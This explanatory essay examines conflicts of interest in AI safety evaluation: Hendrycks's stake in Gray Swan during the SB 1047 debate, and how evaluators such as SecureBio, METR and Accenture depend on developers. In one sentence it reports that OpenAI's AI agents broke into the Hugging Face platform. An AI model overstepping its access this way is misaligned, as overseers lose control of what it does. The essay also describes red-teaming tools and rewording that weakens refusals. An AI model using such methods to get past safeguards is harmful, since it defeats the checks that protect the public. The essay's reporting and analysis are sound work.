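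In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon voluntarily gave up his equity in Anthropic, resigning over the dangers of AI two months before it would have become his to keep. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) quotes him as saying he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His loss is good evidence that he believes what he says about AI. It is not evidence that he is right, and the same is true for Hendrycks, whatever his shares were worth.

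### When a motive matters

The homeowner in the highway example may have taken up the frog's cause to save his house, but there may still be a rare frog in the woods, and anyone who doubts it can send a zoologist to look. Likewise, a person's financial interest cannot make a sound argument unsound. Hendrycks argued that SB 1047 would give companies strong reasons to put safety first. Regardless of who owned shares in Gray Swan, a legislator could judge that claim by reading the bill's duties and penalties and asking how a company would respond to them.

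Supporters of the bill often pointed out that its opponents had far more money at stake. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which fought the bill publicly, took part in xAI's $6 billion fundraising round in May 2024. That round was thirty times what the whole of Gray Swan was worth two years later. Alexander's essay also quotes a complaint that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, criticised the bill in a *Fortune* article that did not mention she had founded an AI start-up backed by the same firm. These interests are good reasons to check what the opponents said, but they do not make Hendrycks more trustworthy, because he had a financial interest too. A larger investment also does not always mean a larger bias, since a few hundred thousand dollars may matter more to a researcher than several million to a billionaire. Investments do not predict opinions very well either, as xAI supported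 the bill even though Andreessen Horowitz part-owned it.

An interest does matter when listeners cannot check a claim and must take the speaker's word for it. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain model could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, and a tester with no stake then reports that it could. If such testers raise the alarm nine times in ten when the danger is real and one time in ten when it is not, the legislator should raise the estimate to about 69 per cent. If owning shares makes a tester three times as likely to raise a false alarm, the same report should raise it only to about 43 per cent. If the tester would raise the alarm just as often whether or not the danger was real, the estimate should stay at 20 per cent.

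The figures are invented, but the pattern is general. A financial interest can make someone's warning worthless as evidence, but it cannot turn the warning into evidence of safety. Critics go too far when they treat a warning as false because the person giving it owns shares, and defenders are also wrong to say that motives never matter.

Listeners have to rely on trust most in biological testing, because testers withhold details that could help an attacker. Commercial secrecy adds to the problem. Gray Swan runs private tests for developers, sometimes on models without their usual safeguards, and Kahn reported that the participants sign nondisclosure agreements. An outsider who hears only that a model "failed" such a test cannot tell whether the tester set a reasonable standard. One remedy is for a second expert with no stake in the result to repeat the test in confidence.

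In his July 2024 testimony, Hendrycks argued for the bill's incentives, and anyone could judge that argument for themselves. His account of how models might be misused depended more on his standing as a researcher, so his shares in a testing company were a reason for the committee to give it somewhat less weight. He didn't mention the shares that day, so members who hadn't learned of them elsewhere could not take them into account.

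## Would the law have brought Gray Swan business?

How much Hendrycks stood to gain from SB 1047 depends on whether the bill would have brought Gray Swan customers. The company said its business did not depend on the bill, while critics said the bill would create its market. The text of the bill settles part of this dispute. The duty to hire an auditor was in a separate clause from the duties to test models and keep a written safety plan, so a company could have earned money from the testing duty without auditing anyone.

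### The audit clause and its amendments

The final text from the California State Legislature required a yearly outside audit from 1 January 2026, covering the bill's whole section on developers' safety duties. The auditor would have reported on the steps the developer had taken to comply, any failures to comply, and the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge of compliance had the power to enforce it. The developer would have published a redacted copy of the report, and the Attorney General could have asked to see the full one.

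The clause called for an "independent audit" but did not define independence. It left that to a state agency, whose binding rules were not due until 1 January 2027, a year after the first audits would have begun. During that year developers would have chosen and paid their own auditors, with only "best practices for auditors" as a guide. The text did not bar an auditor from selling other services to the same developer.

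The audit requirement entered the bill late. In early June 2024, the bill only directed the planned Frontier Model Division to set up an optional scheme for accrediting auditors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made audits compulsory when it heard the bill on 18 June, according to its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before releasing a covered model or using it commercially. The CalMatters transcript of the hearing shows that Wiener accepted the committee's amendments.

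The bill soon required a yearly audit instead of the certificate, still starting in 2028. Plural Policy's summary of the bill has this wording and almost certainly describes the 3 July version, which was current when the dispute broke out. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists only two later sets of amendments, dated 19 and 22 August, so one of them must have moved the start date up to 2026. By then Hendrycks had already announced that he would divest.

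This history makes it less likely that Hendrycks wrote the audit requirement into the bill to benefit his company. The committee's analysis presents the requirement as the committee's own amendment and does not credit the sponsors with the idea. The Center's lobbying arm may still have suggested it privately, since Wiener thanked the committee's staff for working "very intensively" on the bill.

The June wording may also explain Gorrell's mistaken statement that the Division could designate auditors. A few weeks earlier, the committee had wanted the Division to accredit them. An accredited auditor with the power to hold up a release would have been in a much stronger position than one who checked a company's records once a year.

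### Two kinds of audit

In posts Pirate Wires quoted, Hendrycks compared the bill's audits to PwC's work rather than to a judgement of the testing itself.

Confirming that a developer did the testing it promised is different from judging whether the testing was good enough. Suppose a developer's safety plan promises 500 hours of attempts to get a model to explain how to grow a pathogen. An auditor like PwC would check the logs to confirm that testers put in 500 hours. To judge the quality of the testing, someone would have to decide whether 500 hours was enough, whether the testers knew any biology, and whether they had tried the methods a real attacker would use.

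Much of the bill fits Hendrycks's description. The safety plan had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them, so an accountant could work from it. The bill also required a review of internal controls, which is familiar work for accounting firms.

The auditor had to check compliance with the whole section, and parts of it called for judgement. Testing had to be done with "reasonable care" to find out whether the model posed an unreasonable risk, the safeguards had to be "appropriate", and the developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. An auditor could hardly certify compliance with those duties without some view of how good the testing was. Hendrycks had written only that the audits were "more" like PwC's, which is fair, but he made the distinction sharper than the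 bill did.

Gray Swan had also promised never to become a compliance auditor, and it would probably have had commercial reasons to keep that promise. If a developer tested a model with Gray Swan's tool and then hired Gray Swan to audit the results, Gray Swan would have been checking its own work. Any serious rule on independence would have forbidden this, so Gray Swan would have had to choose whether to sell each customer tests or audits. Its founders were also experts in attacking AI systems, with no obvious advantage in reviewing a company's internal controls.

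The audit clause would therefore have brought Gray Swan almost no direct business. An accounting firm might have hired the company to advise on the technical parts of an audit, but Gray Swan's promise arguably ruled that out too.

### Demand for testing tools

Critics had a better case on indirect demand, since Gorrell was right that a tool like Shade could produce the records an auditor needs.

Shade automates red-teaming. In the May 2026 funding announcement, Link described it as an AI agent that attacks other models and agents with methods seen in real use, and finds weaknesses before the product reaches the public. Developers can run it before a release and again whenever they change their software. The 2024 version was presumably simpler but had the same purpose.

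Suppose a developer had trained a covered model that could give real help with a biological weapon, and had then trained it to refuse such requests. The bill would have required the developer to assess, before releasing the model, whether it could enable a critical harm. The testing procedure could take safeguards into account, so the developer could have argued that the refusals made the model safe enough, but it would have needed evidence that they held up under attack. Shade could have supplied that evidence, and the developer could have put the results in the test records that the bill required it to keep. The developer would also have had to reassess its safeguards every year, which could have made Shade a recurring purchase.

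The law would have created much less demand for Cygnet, Gray Swan's attack-resistant language model. A company that had just spent over $100 million on computing power to train its own model would have had little use for someone else's. It might have paid for the method behind Cygnet, since the bill required appropriate safeguards, but that would have been a different product.

The bill would not have required outside red-teaming, but its test for "reasonable care" could have increased demand for it further. Under that test, a court would have considered whether a developer's safety plan was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. If most of those developers had paid outsiders to attack their models, a developer that relied only on its own staff would have had more trouble showing that it took reasonable care.

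An earlier draft, dated 5 June, came closer to requiring outside testing. Developers would have had to explain how their testing accounted for modifications "performed by third-party experts" who were trying to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and would have faced penalties for overlooking a danger that certain recognised "capability-testing" organisations had already identified. Critics could reasonably have pointed to both passages, because they gave outside testers a role in the law while Hendrycks owned part of a testing company and his group sponsored the bill. Neither passage is in the final text, and the committee removed the one about testing organisations a month before Gray Swan launched.

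Several things would have limited the demand. Developers could have done all the testing themselves, and those rich enough to train a covered model were the most likely to have staff who could. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the requirements "not onerous", partly because the risk assessments broadly matched procedures that developers already claimed to follow. If that was true, the law would mostly have required spending that developers were already doing. The committee also noted that the most advanced models of the day used about a tenth of the computing power needed to fall under the bill, so in June 2024 the law would probably have applied to no potential customers.

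The August amendments gave developers less reason to buy testing. According to Tech Policy Press, they limited the Attorney General's power to seek civil penalties before any harm had occurred. A developer that skimped on testing would have risked less money if no harm followed, though the Attorney General could still have asked a court to order it to comply.

Some indirect demand still seems likely. Gray Swan said its business model was "independent from the provisions of the bill", but that could be true even if the company would have sold more had the bill passed.

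### What a stake might have gained

An example with invented figures gives a sense of scale. Suppose the law covers 8 developers and leads each of them to spend $1 million a year on outside testing. If Gray Swan wins 25 per cent of this market, it earns $2 million a year. If investors value the company at 10 times its revenue, the law adds $20 million to its value, and someone who holds 10 per cent of the shares gains $2 million on paper. (The $20 million here has no connection with the disputed figure for what Hendrycks gave up.)

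The calculation multiplies all the inputs together, so doubling any one of them doubles the gain, and the most uncertain inputs matter most. The table changes one input at a time and keeps the others fixed. One of the inputs it changes is the share of the spending that the law causes, which the example sets at 100 per cent.

| Input | Low value | High value | Shareholder's gain, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|
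| Developers covered | 4 | 12 | $1 million to $3 million |
| Yearly spending by each | $100,000 | $5 million | $200,000 to $10 million |
| Gray Swan's market share | 5% | 50% | $400,000 to $4 million |
| Company value as a multiple of revenue | 5 | 20 | $1 million to $4 million |
| Size of the holding | 2% | 20% | $400,000 to $4 million |
| Share of spending caused by the law | 0% | 100% | $0 to $2 million |

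The ranges are invented too, but some are easier to narrow than others. Few companies were likely to train models above the bill's threshold, and anyone could have counted them. Spending per developer is much harder to guess, because one company might buy a cheap software licence while another commissioned months of expert attacks.

The argument depends most on how much of the spending the law would have caused. If developers would have bought three-quarters of the testing without the law, the shareholder's gain falls from $2 million to $500,000. If they would have bought all of it, the shareholder gains nothing from the law, however large the market becomes.

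While the bill was pending, a shareholder would also have had to allow for the chance that it would fail. A 50% chance of passage would halve the expected gain. But investors may pay more for a company as soon as they expect a law to help it, so a shareholder could have profited before any developer bought anything.

Hendrycks's own gain cannot be calculated this way because neither the size of his holding nor Gray Swan's 2024 revenue is public. But the example shows that a few plausible assumptions produce a sum large enough to matter to a researcher, and that one equally plausible assumption reduces that sum to zero.

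### Growth without the law

Newsom vetoed the bill, so Gray Swan had to find customers without it. In May 2026 the company announced that it had raised $40 million from investors. Link reported that Gray Swan had more than 20 customers, including AI developers and large companies in other fields, and named Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the users of its platform. Gray Swan's work also appeared in 11 recent system cards, the documents in which developers describe how they tested a new model.

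By then the company also sold Cygnal, which monitors a running AI system and blocks dangerous behaviour according to rules the customer sets. It also ran Arena, a continuous competition in which more than 15,000 people attacked AI models. Gray Swan used the record of their attacks, over a million in all, to train both Cygnal and Shade. Cygnet was not among the three products in the announcement.

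These sales support the company's claim that it did not need the bill. OpenAI and Meta both used Gray Swan even though they had opposed SB 1047 (Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter also sits on OpenAI's board). Few companies train frontier models, so many of the 20 customers were probably businesses that the bill would never have covered. This fits the July 2024 statement, in which Gray Swan said it wanted to make products for AI developers of any size.

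The list of customers also supports the critics a little. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were among the companies most likely to fall under the bill, so the companies Hendrycks wanted to regulate were potential buyers of his company's products. But they became customers without a law, and the critics lack evidence that a law would have led them to buy more.

The investors' stated reasons for backing Gray Swan had little to do with regulation. Jake Flomenberg of Wing Venture Capital, which led the round with Madrona, said that leading AI developers relied on Gray Swan before releasing models and that corporate security teams were now applying the same standard. Vivek Ramaswami of Madrona cited praise he had heard from security chiefs, cloud companies and AI developers. Such quotations are advertising, and the investors may have had other, unstated reasons. Snowflake, whose investment arm joined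 the round, was also building Gray Swan's protection into its data platform, so it had a commercial reason to want Gray Swan to succeed.

The announcement did mention regulation once, saying that tightening rules around the world were making insecure AI more expensive to use. Gray Swan evidently thought this would help it sell. The funding also came less than six weeks before Illinois became, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the first state to require outside audits of AI models. Investors may have seen such laws coming, since Foley & Lardner (2024) had pointed out that SB 1047 could serve as a template even if California rejected it. Gray Swan therefore grew without SB 1047, though perhaps with some expectation of regulation.

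Gray Swan's later success also does not show how much business SB 1047 would have added. If the bill had become law, the company might have found its 20 customers sooner, or lost some of them to larger firms attracted by a guaranteed market. Much of its business in 2026 came from AI agents that read company data and act on their own, which few businesses were using when the legislature was considering the bill. In July 2024 Gray Swan had just launched and had one publicly known contract, so even two or three customers from the law would have made a considerable difference.

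## The rival view: evaluators depend on the companies they test

By 2026, Gray Swan's customers included Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and anyone who still owned part of the company had two conflicting financial interests. Alarm about AI could lead to a law that brought in more business, as critics had argued. But many existing customers were developers with products to release, and they would rather hear that those products were safe.

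Gorrell criticized only the interest in raising alarm. Other people worry more about evaluators' interest in offering reassurance, partly because it is much more common. Few advocates own shares in a testing company, and those who do can give them up, as Hendrycks did. But almost every outside evaluator, even a nonprofit with no shareholders, depends on developers in a way it can't give up, because nobody can test an unreleased model without its developer's permission.

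The two biases also lead to different mistakes. An evaluator who exaggerates a danger may help bring about a needless law or delay a harmless product, while one who plays it down may leave a developer free to release a model that helps someone make a pathogen. People who think such an attack could kill millions will fear false reassurance more than false alarms, even if it is rarer. That argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that AI adds much to the risk, and a needless law can stay in force for decades.

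### How dependence could soften a report

Suppose a nonprofit with a dozen staff is testing a new model for biological misuse. Before release, the model runs only on computers the developer controls. To find out what information about pathogens the model can produce, the testers also need a version without safety filters, which only the developer can supply. The developer decides how long the test lasts, what information the testers receive and, in some cases, what they may publish.

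Suppose testers find that a model usually refuses dangerous requests, but that rewording a request sometimes gets past the refusal. They could defensibly write that the safeguards are unreliable, or that they are good but could be improved. The blunter description may embarrass the developer during launch week, and the developer can choose a different evaluator for its next model. The testers may therefore prefer the milder wording even if nobody threatens them.

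Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member behind two 2026 laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." She wondered what they were leaving out to keep their access and contracts. Her evidence is second-hand and she named nobody, but an evaluator who feared losing access would be unlikely to complain in public.

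Fees add to the pressure, and developers have been paying for outside tests for some time. Anthropic once invited outsiders to propose new evaluations and offered successful applicants more funding or a letter of intent to buy the finished product, according to The Stack's *Anthropic dangles funding to build valuation tools for AI model safety*. But an evaluator can depend on a developer without taking its money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need independence "financially and otherwise". He asked what happens to an auditor who publishes an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" A nonprofit that charges developers nothing faces the same risk, because its donors fund work that requires developers' permission.

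In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate their terms, so the outcome depends on how much dignity the evaluators have. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release.

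Developers could also make the published record more favourable by choosing the more lenient evaluators, even if all the evaluators are honest. If ten evaluators differ in strictness and developers renew their arrangements only with the five most lenient, the average report becomes more favourable even though no evaluator has changed its findings. Experts raised this concern about Anthropic and OpenAI, which choose their own reviewers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

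Reuters reported in October 2026 that the same two companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were worried about leaks of trade secrets. That worry is reasonable, but details of how a company built a model may be important for judging the risk as well as valuable to competitors. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

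Evaluators also depend on a developer's staff to talk to them. That autumn OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, and told CNBC that its planned work with evaluators would build on existing collaboration with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI fired the employees. But if the remaining staff believe Balesni's account, evaluators may learn less from them even if it is wrong.

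Evaluators have a reason to avoid leniency, because they need a reputation for rigour. Developers hire outsiders partly so that the public will believe the results, and an evaluator that never finds fault soon has little credibility. But this restrains evaluators only if outsiders can tell a lenient report from a strict one, and outsiders rarely see the tests. Andrew Freedman told CNBC that without government oversight evaluators could come to rely on the large developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". His organisation, Fathom, helped draft the FRONTIER Act, which would license evaluators, so he has a policy to promote, but the temptation he describes is common in business.

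A reader who knows which way an evaluator is likely to lean can allow for it. In the earlier example, a legislator who thought there was a 20 per cent chance of serious danger raised that to about 69 per cent after an alarm from an independent tester. Reassurance from the same tester would have lowered it to about 3 per cent. To use invented numbers again, a tester who fears losing access might raise the alarm only half the time when the danger is real and 2 per cent of the time when it is not. Reassurance from this tester should lower the legislator's 20 per cent estimate only to about 11 per cent, but an alarm should raise it to about 86 per cent. A warning from an evaluator who needs the developer's goodwill therefore deserves more attention than the same warning from someone who profits from alarm.

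### SecureBio

The nonprofit SecureBio has both kinds of interest. It tests models for abilities that could aid biological misuse and advises governments on the subject. Its best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical laboratory work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists the test among the three most common public benchmarks in the biological sections of developers' model reports.

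*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) describes SecureBio's policy work that year. SecureBio gave a national security briefing on what frontier models can do, presented to US officials who make export-control policy, and briefed government staff working on biological standards for AI. Its virology test also came up throughout a House of Representatives hearing on AI and biology. SecureBio's staff were therefore telling officials about a danger while selling a way to measure it, much as critics said of Hendrycks. SecureBio is a nonprofit and has no shareholders, but its team tripled in size during the year.

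Mueller and Donoughe, SecureBio's executive director and its head of AI, reported that it had a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which had also funded the Center for AI Safety. They reported several grants from the "Foundation Model Forum", presumably the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers set up. SecureBio also licensed its evaluations to more than one frontier developer, an arrangement they called more durable than one-off projects. They gave no amounts, so their account doesn't show how much SecureBio would lose if the developers stopped paying.

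SecureBio also supplied several developers with training data and lists of dangerous biological topics, which they used to filter what their models learned. If SecureBio later tests one of those models and finds too much knowledge about pathogens in it, SecureBio's own lists may be partly at fault. That possibility gives SecureBio a reason to be lenient, apart from any fees.

Government contracts reduce the dependence on developers. SecureBio (2026) announced in February that the European Commission's AI Office had chosen it to develop tests for biological threats, in support of the EU's AI Act. Its consortium, led by FAR.AI, another AI safety organisation, won the part of the contract covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Over three years SecureBio will adapt existing evaluations for the Commission, including the virology test, build new ones to fill gaps, and compare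 models' scores with those of human experts. It already had a contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

These contracts give SecureBio money that no developer can withdraw, but they increase its financial stake in officials' concern about biological risks. They are also relevant to the critics' claim about power, since a regulator will use a test designed by a group that briefs policymakers. Still, the Commission chose the consortium through a tender, and several other organisations share the work.

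SecureBio's written rules address the danger of leniency more directly. SecureBio states in its principles for model assessment that it asks some for-profit firms to cover the cost of a test and accepts no funding for other tests. It promises to disclose in every public report whether it received funding, and it refuses money that depends on the results. Developers are not allowed to control its research or hide a poor result. They see a report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but SecureBio promises to state whether any deletions affect its conclusions. It also promises to disclose other potential conflicts of interest.

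An evaluator paid only enough to cover its costs has no profit to protect, so it has less temptation to please the company it tests. But those payments still cover salaries, and an organisation that has tripled its staff needs a steady supply of projects. The rule against payment by results can be enforced by checking contracts. A rule about hopes of future work would be harder to enforce, because contracts don't record what an evaluator expects.

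### Three tests for OpenAI

SecureBio's tests of three OpenAI models in 2026 show how these arrangements worked. For GPT-5.5, SecureBio (2026) had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April, which included six weekdays. OpenAI switched off the separate filters that block biological requests so the testers could see more of what the model itself would do. Alongside the automated tests, three biologists with doctorates spent about 22 hours questioning the two versions by hand.

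In the report, the testers praised the model for often redirecting dangerous requests, but found that changing the wording could weaken its refusals. They had not systematically tried to break the safeguards, and wrote that they could not tell whether a highly motivated user would get past them. They concluded that the model's potential to help experts plan something harmful remained a critical concern.

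OpenAI again switched off the filters for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to a limited group of organisations in June. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the testers also received a version that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI suggested how to get the best performance from the model, while SecureBio kept control of the methods. SecureBio's public summary of the test does not give the number of days or the terms of any payment.

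After the limited release, SecureBio tested the safeguards and found that Sol refused 66 per cent of high-risk requests, while the best models refuse more than 90 per cent. SecureBio published this result alongside praise for the model's scientific ability, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it hides bad news to protect its access. In the same summary, SecureBio thanks OpenAI's safety team for the opportunity to run the tests and says it looks forward to more work with frontier developers. Such thanks are normal, but they also show that OpenAI grants the access.

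The conditions were worse for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next major model. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test it before the public release, NPR reported, citing SecureBio's disclosure. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations that SecureBio helped write, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut back its plans to fit the five days, but then got only four business days and a weekend.

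A short test is more likely to produce a reassuring result, even if the testers are honest. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses and the team can find one every two days. It would need twenty days to find them all, so a four-day test would find only two. A careless reader of the shorter report might conclude that the model had only two weaknesses. SecureBio guarded against this by disclosing that it had too little time, which lets readers discount the result. But the disclosure did not give SecureBio more time to test, and it had no power to delay the launch.

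These cases show that controlling what evaluators write is different from controlling what they can find out. SecureBio seems to have kept considerable freedom to criticise OpenAI's models, but OpenAI decided how long SecureBio had to look for problems, and it allowed far less time than SecureBio and its fellow evaluators consider adequate.

### Permission to publish

SecureBio had less freedom in its work for Anthropic. It had published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, a document in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models. By October 2026 it was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Reuters reported that Anthropic was developing three levels of access for evaluators and had placed SecureBio at the lowest, where evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

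Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review. Anthropic may only want to see whether SecureBio handles secrets responsibly before trusting it with more. But SecureBio now knows that the company it is reviewing will judge the review and then decide its future access. Bauer-Kahan described this situation, which can arise without bad intent on either side.

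The August report also contained plenty that a reviewer might criticise. In it, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to catch bioweapons requests had been off for 11 months, covering 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anthropic revealed this itself, so it was not relying on a compliant evaluator to keep the matter quiet. An outside reviewer could still ask how much harm the gap might have allowed and whether the company should have noticed it sooner.

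The need for Anthropic's approval is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's promise that developers cannot conceal unfavourable findings. SecureBio wrote its principles for tests of models, but excluding reviews of a company's own report would be a narrow reading, because the public needs to know in either case whether a developer can block bad news. A reviewer could answer that question by stating in the published review whether Anthropic had asked for any changes.

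### When a developer wants a high score

Dependence on a developer doesn't always encourage an evaluator to report that a model is weak. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (December 2025) describes a joint project with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, which built a test of whether GPT-5 could improve a routine procedure for copying DNA. The model proposed changes, scientists carried them out, and the results went back to the model for the next round. The procedure became 79 times more efficient.

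OpenAI presented this as an early sign that AI could speed up science. It also used the work to inform its own assessments of biological risk, and it chose a harmless experiment and limited the task. A high score was therefore both good publicity and a possible warning. A tester that wanted to please the developer might have been tempted to overstate what the model could do, although OpenAI cautioned that the improvement was specific to this set-up and still needed human scientists.

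OpenAI's article gives no information about payments or investments between the two companies. A stake held by the developer would tie them more closely than a fee, because a shareholder would still own part of the start-up after it found other customers, and might have a say in how it was run. Such a stake would also reverse the conflict alleged against Hendrycks, since the company under test would own part of the tester. Anyone using the evaluator's results to judge a model's safety would first need to know about the stake.

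### METR and Accenture

METR has tried to avoid dependence by refusing developers' money. It says it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, although Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and others have given it access to models and free tokens, the units developers use to bill for computing. Its donors include individuals and philanthropic groups, but it cannot accept donations from frontier developers' employees or at their direction. A small part of its income comes from helping the European AI Office with technical work on assessing the risk of losing control of AI systems.

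This partly answers Sacks's charge about METR's ties to Anthropic. The donation rule, as METR states it, covers staff but does not mention investors. An Anthropic investor could apparently still donate to METR, and would gain if METR's reports helped the company.

METR can increasingly afford to refuse developers' fees. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, CNBC reported, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The commitments may be spread over several years, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the growth is large for an organisation with fewer than 50 full-time staff. METR took no payment when OpenAI brought it in to examine how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face that summer.

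Donations cannot replace access to models, however. METR admitted in one of its reports that working with unreleased models and using products without paying their full computing costs "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", NPR found. The free tokens amount to payment in kind. If a developer withdrew them, METR could buy tokens for models already on sale, but it could not buy access to an unreleased model without the developer's consent.

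In October Anthropic gave METR unusually favourable terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team now had access much like an employee's. Six people received company equipment, office space and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They could not access customer data, legally privileged documents or details of model architecture. Reuters reported that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings. The company can require METR to remove narrowly defined kinds of information, and METR can publicly object without revealing what it removed.

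The terms also bar METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects from seeing the embedded team's material, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. This helps protect secrets, but leaves fewer colleagues able to check the team's judgement. Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff may also come to like them and adopt their assumptions, even without payment. But an evaluator who never enters the building will miss a great deal.

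Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would evaluate and red-team Anthropic's models and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years, and Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for its work.

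In December 2025 Anthropic and Accenture had already announced a joint business group to help companies adopt Anthropic's Claude models, with training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore earns money when its clients choose Claude, which gives it a stake similar to owning shares. If a report found Claude unsafe, Accenture could lose consulting work from those clients, in addition to any fee it might lose from Anthropic.

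Accenture is much larger than METR or SecureBio, so it could survive losing an evaluation contract far more easily. It also announced a similar partnership with OpenAI, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). The second partnership makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic and less likely to favour Anthropic over its main rival. But it doesn't reduce the conflict of interest over findings that would make clients wary of advanced AI in general, since those could hurt Accenture's business with both developers.

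More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the Accenture announcement. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the signatories wanted embedded evaluators to have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers they assess. Accenture does not meet that condition. When NPR asked about the potential conflict, Accenture pointed to the two companies' press releases, which do not address it, and Anthropic did not respond.

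Anthropic has defended paying Accenture by citing "the importance and urgency of this work". It acknowledged that there was no settled way to fund independent evaluation, and said that money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Its October announcement added that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture may be large enough to meet that standard, but Anthropic's wording does not cover the commercial ties that the researchers wanted to rule out.

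Anthropic also compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but conceded that the parallel was imperfect. One large difference is that a bank cannot choose its examiners or decide whether to have them back, whereas Anthropic chose both METR and Accenture. So far it has given stronger publication rights to METR, which it does not pay, and its newer arrangements with Accenture and SecureBio are more limited.

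## How individual conflicts have been handled

A person with a conflict of interest has fewer choices than METR, which can refuse developers' money, or Anthropic, which can change the terms on which evaluators enter its offices. For example, a councillor who owns part of a cleaning company could divest before the council votes on the cleaning contract, keep her shares and leave the room for the vote (recusal), or resign from the council or the company.

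Two of Gray Swan's founders faced such conflicts within weeks of each other in 2024. Hendrycks gave up his stake in the company, while Kolter joined OpenAI's board and kept his post at Gray Swan.

### Hendrycks's shares

In July 2024 Gray Swan announced that Hendrycks had "decided to divest", but not that he had done so. In November Goldman wrote only that he had said he would divest, though her article also quoted him as saying of his new post at Scale AI, "As with other advisory roles, I don't have any equity." He had agreed to stay on as an adviser to Gray Swan, so if he was still advising the company that November, his statement implies that he no longer had the shares. This is fair evidence that he divested, although it is his own account and doesn't say when he gave up the shares or who received them.

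The effect of giving up the shares depends on who received them and on what terms. If Hendrycks sold them for a fixed sum, he no longer gained from the company's growth, but he would still have gained if the price depended on its later performance. If he gave them to a relative or to a charity he ran, he might still have cared what they were worth. If he handed them back to the company, the other owners benefited. For example, if he held 20 of 100 shares and the company cancelled them, the stake of a co-founder with another 20 would have risen from 20 to 25 per cent. Gray Swan's statement is compatible with all of these arrangements.

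If the transfer went through, Hendrycks could campaign for SB 1047 in August without profiting from any customers the bill brought Gray Swan, so the accusation about money no longer applied. But when he announced his decision, the bill had been before the legislature for more than five months and he had already testified for it. Divestment could not undo any influence the shares had on his earlier work. Legislators would have had to read the earlier drafts, including the June passages that gave outside testers a role, to judge that influence.

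Hendrycks still had other reasons to want Gray Swan to succeed. He had helped found it, and its success reflected well on his research. Wing Venture Capital's *Investing in Gray Swan* credits the company's team with benchmarks that developers and governments use to decide whether a model is safe to release, including one that measures hazardous knowledge in language models. That description fits the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the test Hendrycks built with Scale AI. So an investor was apparently still using Hendrycks's work to promote the company long after he had promised to give up his shares.

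Gray Swan's statement also did not rule out paying Hendrycks or giving him new shares later, though that doesn't mean anyone offered him either. Promising to refuse them, or leaving his advisory post, would have separated him more fully from the company. It is unclear how long he remained an adviser. In late 2026, Gray Swan's leadership page, *Research-First AI Security*, called only Fredrikson and Kolter co-founders and did not mention Hendrycks, but it listed no advisers.

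### Advising for a dollar

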